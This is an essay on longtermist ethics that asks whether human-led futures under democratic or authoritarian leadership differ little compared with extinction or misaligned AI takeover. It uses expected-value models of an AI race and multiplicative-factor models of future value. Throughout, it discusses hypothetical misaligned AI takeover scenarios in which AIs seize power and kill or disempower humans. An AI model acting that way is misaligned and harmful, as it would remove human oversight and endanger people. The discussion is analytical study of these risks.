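# Whether differences between human-led futures are small compared with human extinction

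## The question and how to measure it

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Longtermists tend to worry about human extinction because it would cut off everything that might have come later. Some longtermists, along with some cosmopolitans (people who give equal weight to beings whatever their nation), also hold that any future in which humans stay in charge, whether under democrats or dictators, is worth vastly more than one in which everyone dies or AI systems take over. On that view, who leads matters far less than whether humans survive and stay in control. Critics answer that permanent tyranny or suffering on a vast scale could be as bad as extinction or worse, and that even a comfortable future might miss most of the value it could have achieved.

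The disagreement matters in practice for decisions about advanced AI. A country that hurries to build the most powerful systems lowers the chance that a rival builds them first, but probably raises the chance that nobody controls them. How much extra danger is worth accepting depends on how much worse the rival's future would be. The usual example is the United States and China, and officials in either country could apply the same reasoning to the other.

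### Four outcomes

The comparison involves four outcomes. In a democratic-led future, humans keep the power to decide what happens, and a democracy or group of democracies has the most say when powerful AI arrives. In an authoritarian-led future, humans keep that power too, but an authoritarian state has the most say. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control. Extinction means that all humans die and leave no successors that humans would value.

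The labels for the two human-led futures describe who is ahead at the start, which may be a poor guide to what follows. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, called it naive to think an American victory would put "democracy" in control, since it might instead let whoever held office at the time entrench their power.

Takeover and extinction are the two outcomes people most often conflate. As Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), people who quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability of an AI catastrophe, may mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. So Elon Musk's figure of around 20% and the 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may refer to different outcomes. Formal work also conflates them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled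 Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race in which loss of control, a destructive war between the racers and catastrophic misuse all have a utility of 0. The philosopher William MacAskill starts *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought, by grouping extinction and misaligned takeover together as "roughly zero-value" futures.

AI takeover and human extinction differ for the people alive at the time. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than making deals with humans and largely keeping them. He guesses that such a takeover would kill around half of the people then living, on average, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. Keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under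 a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for humans might be enough for the AIs to spare them. Of the 25%, about 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion that kills everyone anyway. The rest come from AIs that actively want people dead and from killing during the takeover itself. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and one reader who liked the argument still gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little, which would make extinction far more likely. How often takeover would lead to extinction is very uncertain, but the two terms would be interchangeable only if takeover were nearly certain to kill everyone.

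The aftermath also differs. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that after a takeover the AIs would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own, whether or not they had killed anyone. Calling that bad in the long run means judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, which is a judgement about quality. He sees no strong reason for people who trust themselves to rank AI rule against human rule to refuse a view on whether American or Chinese hegemony would be better. That seems right as a point about method, but it doesn't settle how large the differences are. Someone can still hold that human societies differ a little from one another and enormously from anything misaligned AIs would build. MacAskill allows for this and still thinks human-led futures vary dramatically in value.

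MacAskill thinks that if every human died but most other mammals survived, some other species would more likely than not eventually rebuild civilisation. This is why the definition of extinction needs its clause about successors. A takeover can destroy nearly everything of value without wiping out humanity. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI disempowers humans, creates a future of near-zero value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

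### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the clearest early statement of the strategic disagreement in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), on his blog Cold Takes. He describes two ways of thinking about the arrival of AI that can automate scientific and technological progress. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building such systems too fast or too recklessly, so the priority is for countries to coordinate and take their time. In the "competition" frame, it matters most which governments, companies and people are first in line, because they will make the crucial decisions. The frames often lead to opposite recommendations. For example, someone in the competition frame may want to speed up a favoured country's AI industry, which looks harmful to someone in the caution frame.

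Under the caution frame, Karnofsky ranks the kinds of transition the world might go through. Misaligned AI is the worst. The second worst is what he calls adversarial technological maturity, in which people still control their machines, but rival countries or coalitions expand and multiply as fast as they can, perhaps fighting openly, and a single person or regime may end up ruling much of the galaxy permanently. A transition in which countries negotiate limits in advance would be better. The best would be a long period of reflection, in which humanity puts off every irreversible step while it works out what it wants.

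Karnofsky's ladder ranks ways of making the transition, so it has no rung for "the rival wins". A rival's victory could belong on almost any rung, depending on what the rival did with it. He also warns in a footnote that the order isn't absolute. Some versions of adversarial maturity could be worse than misaligned AI, for example if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering. That rules out the strongest form of the cosmopolitan claim, that *every* human-led future beats a takeover.

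Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition because helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more stirring than avoiding an accident that would hurt everyone, people are overconfident about who the good guys are, and speeding up a lab or a country is lucrative and exciting work. Still, he put serious weight on both competition and caution, and was quite uncertain which mattered more. He also noted that a person who cares most about caution might want one country to hurry now, so that it has a lead it can use for safety later. The first open question he listed was how hard it is to align AI with what people want. In an informal survey on this question, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents gave less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, and others gave more than 95%.

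### A scale from extinction to the best achievable future

"Vastly worse" is hard to argue about without units. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays, sets extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. On this scale, a eutopia is a future worth more than 0.9, and a mostly-great future is one worth more than 0.5.

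The numbers in between come from gambles. Extinction counts for 0, so a coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction is worth half as much as eutopia. Eutopia is therefore more than twice as good as some future F exactly when the toss is better than getting F for certain. Gambles with other odds give more precise values. For example, F is worth 0.9 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction. Futures worse than extinction get negative numbers by the same method. F is worth −1 if a coin toss between F and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

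The zero point of the scale has to be near-term, painless extinction. A future in which the population dwindled to nothing over a million happy years would have great value, and one that ended in a slow, agonising extinction could have negative value.

Placing a pleasant, prosperous future below 0.5 on this scale means hoping that the world instead gets a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance that everyone dies. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this preference doesn't seem intuitively obvious, even for futures they end up placing below 0.5. They also distinguish hoping for the gamble from choosing it, since a person can think the gamble better and still think it very wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

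Some moral views don't fit on the scale. The method assumes that any two prospects can be compared under a given view, and that these comparisons obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity (if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z). If someone thinks a stable dictatorship and a risky freedom are incomparable, the method can't assign a number to either.

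### The expected-value formula

With a scale in hand, the choice between racing and going slowly becomes a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance of a misaligned takeover, and *T* the value of the future if one happens. *T* is already an average, over takeovers that kill everyone and takeovers that don't. With probability 1 − *p* there is no takeover and humans stay in charge. In that case let *q* be the chance that the rival leads, *B* the value of the rival's future and *A* the value of one's own side's. A human-led future is then worth (1 − *q*)*A* + *qB* on average. Weighting the two branches by their chances gives the expected value:

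EV = *pT* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *q*)*A* + *qB*]

Extinction by other routes, such as a nuclear war, would add a further branch with a value of 0.

This is similar to the model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which approximates the value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by the expected value given survival. The formula above splits the second factor according to who leads. Forethought can drop the non-survival term because it defines non-survival as only those outcomes that leave the future's value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. It grants that, from many perspectives, a future after AI takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly 0. The value could even be negative, if the AIs spread worthless structures through space that alien civilisations would have put to good use.

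Suppose *A* = 1, *B* = 0.9 and *T* = 0. On a slow path, the chance of takeover is 10% and the rival has a 50% chance of leading. Racing cuts the rival's chance to 20% but raises the chance of takeover. How much can the chance of takeover rise before racing is worse than the slow path?

| | Slow path | Racing, at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover, *p* | 0.10 | about 0.128 |
| Chance that the rival leads, *q* | 0.5 | 0.2 |
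| Average value of a human-led future | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Expected value | 0.855 | 0.855 |

Racing pays only if (1 − *p*) × 0.98 is more than 0.855, so it must raise *p* by less than about 2.8 percentage points. The general expression, when *T* is 0 and *q′* is the rival's chance under racing, is

largest acceptable rise in *p* = (1 − *p*)(*q* − *q′*)(*A* − *B*) / [*A* − *q′*(*A* − *B*)]

which here is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.98, or 0.0276. Thirty points off the chance of a rival-led future buy fewer than three points of takeover risk, because a rival's victory costs a tenth of the value and a takeover costs all of it.

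Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of any action into an existential impact, from changing the chance of catastrophe, and a trajectory impact, from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. If racing raised the chance of takeover by five points, to 15%, the existential impact would be −0.0475 and the trajectory impact +0.0255, a net loss. The two would cancel if racing raised the chance by 2.8 points.

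Setting *A* to 1 is generous, since it assumes that one's own side achieves a best feasible future, and MacAskill thinks a surviving humanity should expect less than a tenth of that. But when *T* is 0, only the ratio of *A* to *B* affects the answer, so *A* = 0.1 and *B* = 0.09 give the same 2.8 points.

The probabilities are illustrative, and treating them as separate is a simplification. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the argument that, if the opponent is racing anyway, joining in adds little risk and greatly reduces the opponent's chance of dominance. It replies that no country is certain to race, and that racing changes the opponent's incentives and may start the race one feared. If so, racing could raise *p* by more than a country's own haste would suggest and cut *q* by less than the country hopes. The chance of takeover may also depend on who is ahead. *China won't win the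 AI race* suggests that the Chinese Communist Party might be quicker than Washington to stop an AI that threatened it, because the Party is so preoccupied with holding power. It also raises the concern that officials in an authoritarian system would hide bad news.

Other models set the zero of their utility scale at a different point, which makes their numbers hard to compare with these. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets the utility of winning at 1 and lets the cost of losing control exceed 1, so a country can lose more from a takeover than it could gain from victory. That cost is measured relative to the value of winning, and a person could accept it without any view on how a rival-led future compares with extinction.

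People who disagree about racing often disagree about *p*, as Karnofsky's survey suggests. But two people who agree on every probability in the table can still reach opposite conclusions, largely because they disagree about *B*. The 0.9 in the example means that it would be worth accepting up to a 10% risk of extinction to replace the rival's future with one's own side's. Many people would find that risk far too high, while others would accept a higher one. The forum post *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* supports the second view, suggesting that a future under the Chinese Communist Party could give most beings reasonable welfare and still miss vastly greater value.

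Officials may not be using this scale. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Officials who reason this way may be counting only their own nation's losses, whereas *A* and *B* measure how good a future is for everyone in it, including the rival's citizens.

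## The argument that any human future far outvalues extinction

During the Cold War, people in the West argued about whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning whether Soviet rule would be better or worse than nuclear war. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) thought the question too narrow because it neglected people in enemy and uninvolved countries and, perhaps most seriously, the effects of nuclear war on future generations. He thought an argument against nuclear deterrence could still start by comparing the two outcomes, provided it had a broader foundation.

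Counting future generations makes extinction look far worse than conquest, because an enemy's rule might end and extinction wouldn't. People now reason about AI in much the same way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that the United States could lose a race with China or start a war that turned nuclear, and that losing control of a superintelligent AI could be far worse than either. They still take a rival's victory seriously, calling it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could sustain totalitarian rule.

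### Parfit, Bostrom and Ord

Derek Parfit (1984) gave the argument its best-known form at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. His reason is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

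He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness would regret the lost achievements in science, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community, the greatest of which would come in future centuries.

In Parfit's comparison, people can recover from the catastrophe. The survivors of his 99% war suffer terribly, but their descendants can still have the billion years. A permanent dictatorship would be a different kind of loss, which the comparison doesn't measure. People who care most about moral progress should probably consider that loss very large, since such a dictatorship could end moral progress for good.

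In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumes that it has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. Computers powered by the same stars could run about 10³⁸ simulated human minds. Even without the simulations, every second's delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in return for reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. His argument concerns when and whether people reach the stars, but not which people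 do.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom first assumes, cautiously, that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of ordinary length. If people settle space and minds can run on computers, his estimate is 10⁵² lives. Even using the lower estimate, cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. He proposes a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

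But Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, not just extinction. Forethought points out that a stable global totalitarian regime would count if the world never escaped it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) similarly defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and includes inescapable dystopias, such as one that a few people enforce on everyone else. Ord hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then reflect for a long time on what to do with its future. On this view, survival is so valuable partly because it leaves room to correct mistakes, which a permanent tyranny might not.

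So neither Bostrom nor Ord holds that any human-led future will do. The stronger claim borrows their figures and leaves out the dystopias. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The future could contain vastly more of what makes life worth living than the past and present put together.
2. Extinction would lose all of this, and a misaligned AI takeover would lose nearly all of it.
3. Any future in which humans stay in control would keep most of it.
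4. So replacing one human-led future with another matters little compared with extinction or takeover.

The population figures support the claim about how much the future could contain, but the claim that any human-led future would keep most of it needs a separate argument.

### Why human-led futures might be close to one another

One reason is shared human nature. Chinese and American officials, like the people they govern, get bored, love their children and dislike pain. On this argument, the two countries' disagreements are tiny compared with the difference between either of them and a machine with more or less random goals.

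In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines machine minds that have nearly all of human value with one part missing. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might pursue the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend without caring whether it had done either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible. He doesn't expect intelligence to supply the missing part. He thinks human boredom, which demands novelty for its own sake, is a peculiar product of evolution, and that most possible goal-directed minds would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they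 had found.

Nate Soares (2023) takes the same view in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He writes that minds can want many kinds of future, and that the ones humans want form a very narrow band. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that humans care at least slightly about the preferences of powerless creatures, and that nobody has given a good argument that AIs wouldn't. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

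If Yudkowsky is right about machines, human values are necessary for a good future, but it remains open whether having humans in charge is sufficient. The fragility argument may even suggest that it isn't. If a future can lose nearly all its value because one thing is missing, a human ruler with godlike power could also leave that thing out. A dictator's own capacity for boredom gives some protection, but he needn't care whether his subjects' lives are repetitive or whether the achievements they are proud of are real. Yudkowsky says that only some of the possible losses would be fatal, so perhaps human rulers would avoid those. Someone who condemns AI takeover because value is fragile, but excuses every human regime because humans share a nature, needs to argue that they would.

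The other main reason is abundance. With technology far beyond today's, even a selfish ruler could give everyone a good life using a tiny share of the available resources. On Bostrom's figures, ten billion people need one star, so a ruler who held the whole supercluster could keep them all in comfort with a ten-trillionth of it. A ruler who refused even that would have to be actively cruel or extraordinarily indifferent.

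That argument is quite persuasive about the people alive at the time, but it applies much less to the rest of the supercluster. If value simply adds up across lives, a future with ten billion comfortable people where there could have been 10²³ is about a ten-trillionth as good as it could have been.

Forethought examines a more ambitious version of the argument, which also covers the remaining stars. Suppose the utility people get from spending *x* on themselves levels off as *x* grows, while the utility they get from spending *y* on moral goods rises roughly in a straight line. A rich enough person then spends almost everything on moral goods. For example, if utility is ln *x* + *ky* and *k* is one in a million, the person spends a million units on themselves and every further unit on what they think is good. Someone with a trillion units spends 99.9999% of them that way. According to the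 argument, only people with essentially no wish to do good would behave otherwise, and such people are rare.

Forethought raises several objections. Some selfish wants can never be fully satisfied, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as a hobby. Others can be satisfied for one person but not for a group. Someone who wants to be the richest person in existence needs no more money for that purpose once they are, but many people who each want to be the richest could compete without limit. And spending on moral goods helps only if people are right about what is good. A ruler might, for example, spend a trillion units building temples to a favoured god.

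This last objection seems to me the most damaging to the claim that human-led futures are close in value. Abundance makes it more likely that people's moral ideals shape the universe, and human societies differ in their moral ideals.

### Scale leaves the ratio unchanged

Suppose a human-led future has *N* units of resources, such as stars or centuries, and that one side would get an average value of *a* from each unit while the rival would get *b*. The two futures are worth *Na* and *Nb*, and extinction is worth 0 whatever *N* is. The loss from a rival's victory, as a share of the loss from extinction, is then

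(*Na* − *Nb*) / *Na* = 1 − *b*/*a*

and *N* cancels out. Take Bostrom's cautious 10¹⁶ lives and suppose that the rival's future is always 5% worse. Extinction costs 10¹⁶ lives. The rival's victory costs the equivalent of 5 × 10¹⁴, which is more than 60,000 times the number of people now alive. Extinction is 20 times worse. With 10⁵² lives, both losses are unimaginably larger and extinction is still 20 times worse.

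Forethought gives an example in which this matters for a decision. In it, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice, but it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. It would be worth having only if the risk of extinction were above 5%, whether the future holds ten billion people or 10⁵².

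Large numbers can even widen the gap between human futures. If value adds up across lives, a happy civilisation that stayed on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁶ of a possible 10⁵² lives, or a trillionth of a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. If one country's leaders wanted to settle space and another's wanted to stay on Earth, the same figures that make extinction look so bad would make the choice between the two countries look almost as important as preventing it.

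The argument is strong if the differences between human-led futures fade. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years and then gave way to something better would spoil only a millionth of the next billion years, whereas extinction would lose all of them. Much of the argument's appeal probably comes from picturing a rival's victory as temporary. Forethought replies that advanced AI may lead to effectively permanent decisions, including the creation of a world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the division of space among its settlers. The argument is much weaker if a tyranny would be permanent.

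### Premises that would close the gap

If the difference between *a* and *b* lasts, the argument also needs a reason to think the difference is small. One possible reason is that most human-led futures end up close to the best achievable one. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would, over time, "asymptote to the optimal track". Forethought doubts this, giving the example of an immortal dictator with unchallenged power. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or, if learning it would automatically change his mind, he might avoid learning it.

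Resources might also be divided among groups that settle different regions of space. Some groups could create wonderful societies while others waste what they have, so the total value could fall anywhere between zero and the best possible. Which groups hold more power when settlement begins would then affect the outcome, perhaps permanently.

The other candidate is that value levels off as resources grow. Suppose a future's value is tanh(*S*), where *S* is its total wellbeing in suitable units. This function rises steeply at first, then flattens out towards 1. A future with *S* = 6 is worth 0.99999 and one with *S* = 3 is worth 0.995, so halving wellbeing loses about half a percent of the value, while extinction loses all of it. Many people's intuitions fit this shape. Forethought describes a hundred billion wonderfully happy people living freely on a restored Earth or beyond it, and finds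 it intuitive that nothing could be good enough to justify swapping this for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better.

The ceiling has to be at a convenient height, however, low enough for most human-led futures to get near it but far enough above the present world to allow the huge gains that make extinction so bad. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and vast alien civilisations already exist, everything humans do changes the total by only a tiny amount. The curve is almost straight over so small a range, so a person who accepts the ceiling should compare human futures almost as if there were no ceiling, and the ratio goes back to roughly 1 − *b*/*a*.

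Parfit also considered a ceiling, but only on the value of *quantity* within any one period, and he combined it with the view that quality always matters. On this combined view, once a population is large enough, making it larger adds no value, but how well people live still makes one future better than another. This would give someone who expects lives under the rival to be worse no reason to think the difference is small.

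Parfit also could not accept the combination once he added suffering, whose badness he thought had no upper limit. He imagined an enormous, very happy population in which one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. The combination implies that this outcome is very bad if everyone lives in the same century, because the value of happiness reaches its limit while the badness of suffering keeps adding up, but very good if the same people are spread over many centuries. He called this the Absurd Conclusion and wrote that he couldn't believe it.

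Someone unsure about these premises should average over the possibilities, weighted by their probability, rather than act on the most likely one. Suppose a person gives a 50% chance that the rival's future is worth 99% as much as their own side's, and a 50% chance that it is worth half as much. The average is 74.5%. In the earlier example, where racing cuts the rival's chance of leading from 50% to 20% and the slow path has a 10% chance of takeover, the largest acceptable rise in takeover risk is about 0.3 percentage points if the rival's future is worth 99% as much. If it is worth 74.5% as much, the largest acceptable rise is about 7.3 points. So a substantial chance that the gap is large matters a lot, even to someone who thinks it is probably small.

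When the uncertainty is moral rather than factual, this averaging also assumes that value on different moral views can be measured in a common unit. One way to get such a unit is to set extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view. Forethought lists several other ways, and notes that philosophers haven't agreed on any of them, or even on whether such comparisons mean anything.

### What cosmopolitans can say about human control

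Cosmopolitanism helps the argument in one respect. Part of what Americans would lose under Chinese leadership, and Chinese people under American leadership, is national standing. One country's loss is largely the other's gain, so someone who weighs both populations equally can mostly ignore it. But that person must also count bad government in the rival country as heavily as bad government at home. If they think a regime oppresses its own citizens, they have reason to worry about it lasting forever, wherever they live.

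The same impartiality raises the question of why species should matter in the comparison if nationality shouldn't. Christiano, in his comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, summarises a position he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Rich Sutton. On this view, humans would prefer a future that followed human wishes, but they shouldn't make huge sacrifices for one, or keep AIs as slaves for ever to get it. The position also holds that people today benefit from past changes in values that their ancestors might have opposed, and that the picture of AIs covering the universe in paperclips exaggerates the importance of human control, because a real AI civilisation probably wouldn't be so sterile.

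Soares accepts much of the cosmopolitan ideal. He would count it as a win if the future were full of strange artificial minds having their own kinds of fun. He wants AIs to share human values because those values include caring about other minds, and he doesn't expect AIs to acquire that concern by themselves. *Value is Fragile* similarly argues that the wish to embrace alien minds is a human value, one that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't have.

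On this account, human control matters because of the values humans would probably carry into the future. That is a good reason to fear misaligned AI, but it also means the values of the particular humans in charge matter. A dictator who cared nothing for other minds would lack the values that were supposed to make human control worth protecting.

Someone could also argue that human control matters in itself. One commenter on Soares's post takes roughly this view, calling himself a human-centric "carbon chauvinist" and asking why his selfish desires should count for less than his inclusive ones. This view does separate every human-led future from every AI-led one. But anyone who holds it has given up impartiality about species, and would need to explain why partiality towards a nation is any worse. They might appeal instead to humanity's right to govern itself, but a permanent dictatorship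 would deny that right to every human except the dictator.

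## How much a decent but imperfect future can lose

A rival's victory could be a great loss even without tyranny or misery. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so a civilisation could survive, grow rich and satisfy almost everyone in it while losing most of what it could have achieved. They say much less about whether one group of humans would fall further short of the best than another.

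### Moral mistakes in a prosperous world

Their first evidence is historical. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid rank. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame this on prevailing moral beliefs rather than poverty, and note that even the victims often didn't see anything wrong. They think the present is a moral catastrophe too. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. People with other moral outlooks condemn the present for different reasons. Opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists to extreme inequality and alienating work. These outlooks can't all be right about what has gone wrong, but almost all of them imply that a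 rich society can go badly wrong without noticing.

Wealth and knowledge may not fix all this. *No Easy Eutopia* lists questions that wealth leaves open, such as how many people there should be, and many of them have no safe answer. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so the best future might hold vast numbers of beings with fairly modest lives, and a small, blissful population would miss almost all the value. On a critical-level view, a life adds value if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold and subtracts value if it falls below, so the vast population could make the world worse.

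A decent future could also lose much of its value through how it treats digital minds. If people own them as they own software, the minds might live much worse lives than they could have had. But if the minds get the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster on views that give special weight to human values. Future leaders might also care less about benefits merely because they come later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for about a 400-millionth of the same benefit today, so leaders would give up enormous later gains for tiny early ones.

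The people living in such a future might have no complaints. Nobody misses the extra people who could have existed, and a society could engineer its members to be content with mediocre circumstances. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that great futures look closer than they are because people imagine that one more improvement would make life nearly ideal, then raise their standards when they get it.

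All this makes it plausible that a comfortable future could fall far short. We learn less from it about how futures led by the United States and China would compare, because either country could make most of these mistakes. Both have factory farms, for example, and neither knows the ideal population of a galaxy. A mistake that both would make lowers the value of both futures and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

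### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating a future's value as the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, to explain how one flaw could ruin an otherwise wonderful future. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.021. They also imagine drawing each factor at random from between 0 and 1, so that the average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected product of *N* factors is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

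The product can be small even if no factor is very low. Suppose one future scores 0.8 on each of eight factors and another scores 0.7. The first is worth 0.8⁸, or 0.17, and the second 0.7⁸, or 0.06. Replacing the first future with the second loses 0.11, about two thirds of the 0.17 lost if extinction replaces it, even though the two futures differ by only 0.1 on each factor and might seem similar.

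The result depends heavily on the number of factors. The table below varies only that number, keeping the scores at 0.8 and 0.7. Its last column returns to the earlier racing example, which has a 10% chance of AI takeover on the slow path.

| Number of factors | Value at 0.8 each | Value at 0.7 each | Loss, as a share of the loss from extinction | Largest acceptable rise in takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
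| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 12.5% | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 33% | 9.5 points |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 49% | 14.6 points |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 66% | 20.4 points |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0008 | 93% | 30.9 points |

With eight factors, it would be worth raising the chance of takeover from 10% to 30% to make the rival's victory less likely. This is a surprising conclusion to draw from gaps of a tenth, and there are several reasons to distrust it.

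Nobody can say how many factors there are, and the result depends on the number. If "freedom" scores 0.8 and someone splits it into political freedom and personal freedom, each scoring 0.8, the future's calculated value falls by a fifth although nothing in that future has changed. The table also assumes that the rival does worse on every factor. If the rival does worse on just one of the eight, the loss is 12.5% of what extinction would lose. If each side is ahead on four, the products are equal.

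It also isn't clear that the factors should be multiplied. If value were the average of the factors, the loss would be 12.5% however many there were. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication mainly with two analogies. Individual wealth is distributed roughly as one would expect if many factors multiplied together. And a person who has everything except freedom from chronic pain or severe depression may be much closer in wellbeing to the median person than to someone whose life is going superbly. But neither analogy involves a comparison with extinction. Most people would presumably say a median life is far better than no life, so the second analogy shows only that one serious problem can remove much of the advantage an excellent life has over an ordinary one.

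The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because every factor is above 0. Simply allowing negative factors doesn't work well. If one factor is negative, raising the others makes the future worse, which is sometimes right, since a large civilisation of miserable people is worse than a small one. But two negative factors multiply to give a positive number, so the model would count a future that is terrible in two ways as good. Moorhouse has said that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely.

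The assumption that the factors are independent is also questionable. Suppose all five depend entirely on how well a society finds and corrects its mistakes, so they always have the same random score. Each factor still averages 0.5, but the expected product rises from 0.03 to 0.17. MacAskill accepts that correlation can greatly improve the expected future in this way. Correlation makes good futures less rare, but it could also widen the differences between countries. If the quality of a government affects every factor, two governments of different quality will differ on all five at once, as the table assumes.

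Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-run future, has a different objection. If the future depends on a great many factors, society will still get many of them wrong after people fix some. Going from a ten-billionth of the best achievable value to a billionth is a tenfold improvement but still leaves almost nothing. Shulman thinks far more value lies in worlds where things tend to go right, perhaps because better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth push societies in a good direction. In those worlds the priority is to prevent a catastrophe that would derail the process, and his examples include a permanent dictatorship by an AI or a human.

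This affects how to average over uncertainty. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a fragile world, where their own side's future is worth a billionth and the rival's a ten-billionth, and a robust world, where the two are worth 1 and 0.95. The rival's future is 90% worse in the fragile world and 5% worse in the robust one, which averages to 47.5%. But its expected value is only about 5% lower, because nearly all the value is in the robust world. The average in the previous section avoided this problem because it assumed that one's own side's future was worth the same in both cases.

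MacAskill replied that he agrees with Shulman if there are a hundred factors, but is less sure if there are five. He also thinks the argument works when the uncertainty is about whether people will come to hold good values, but not when it is about which moral theory is right. In the second case, one first has to decide how much is at stake on each theory.

### Fussy and easygoing moral views

*No Easy Eutopia* calls a moral view "fussy" if it implies that a surviving civilisation would have a very small chance, say less than 1%, of achieving most of the possible value unless people tried harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. On an "easygoing" view, many of the likely futures come close to the best.

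The clearest fussy views are unbounded and linear, meaning that value has no ceiling and the most that people can achieve grows in proportion to their resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. People would also have to use the resources well. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very plausible that only a small fraction of the likely uses would be even half as good as the best one. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

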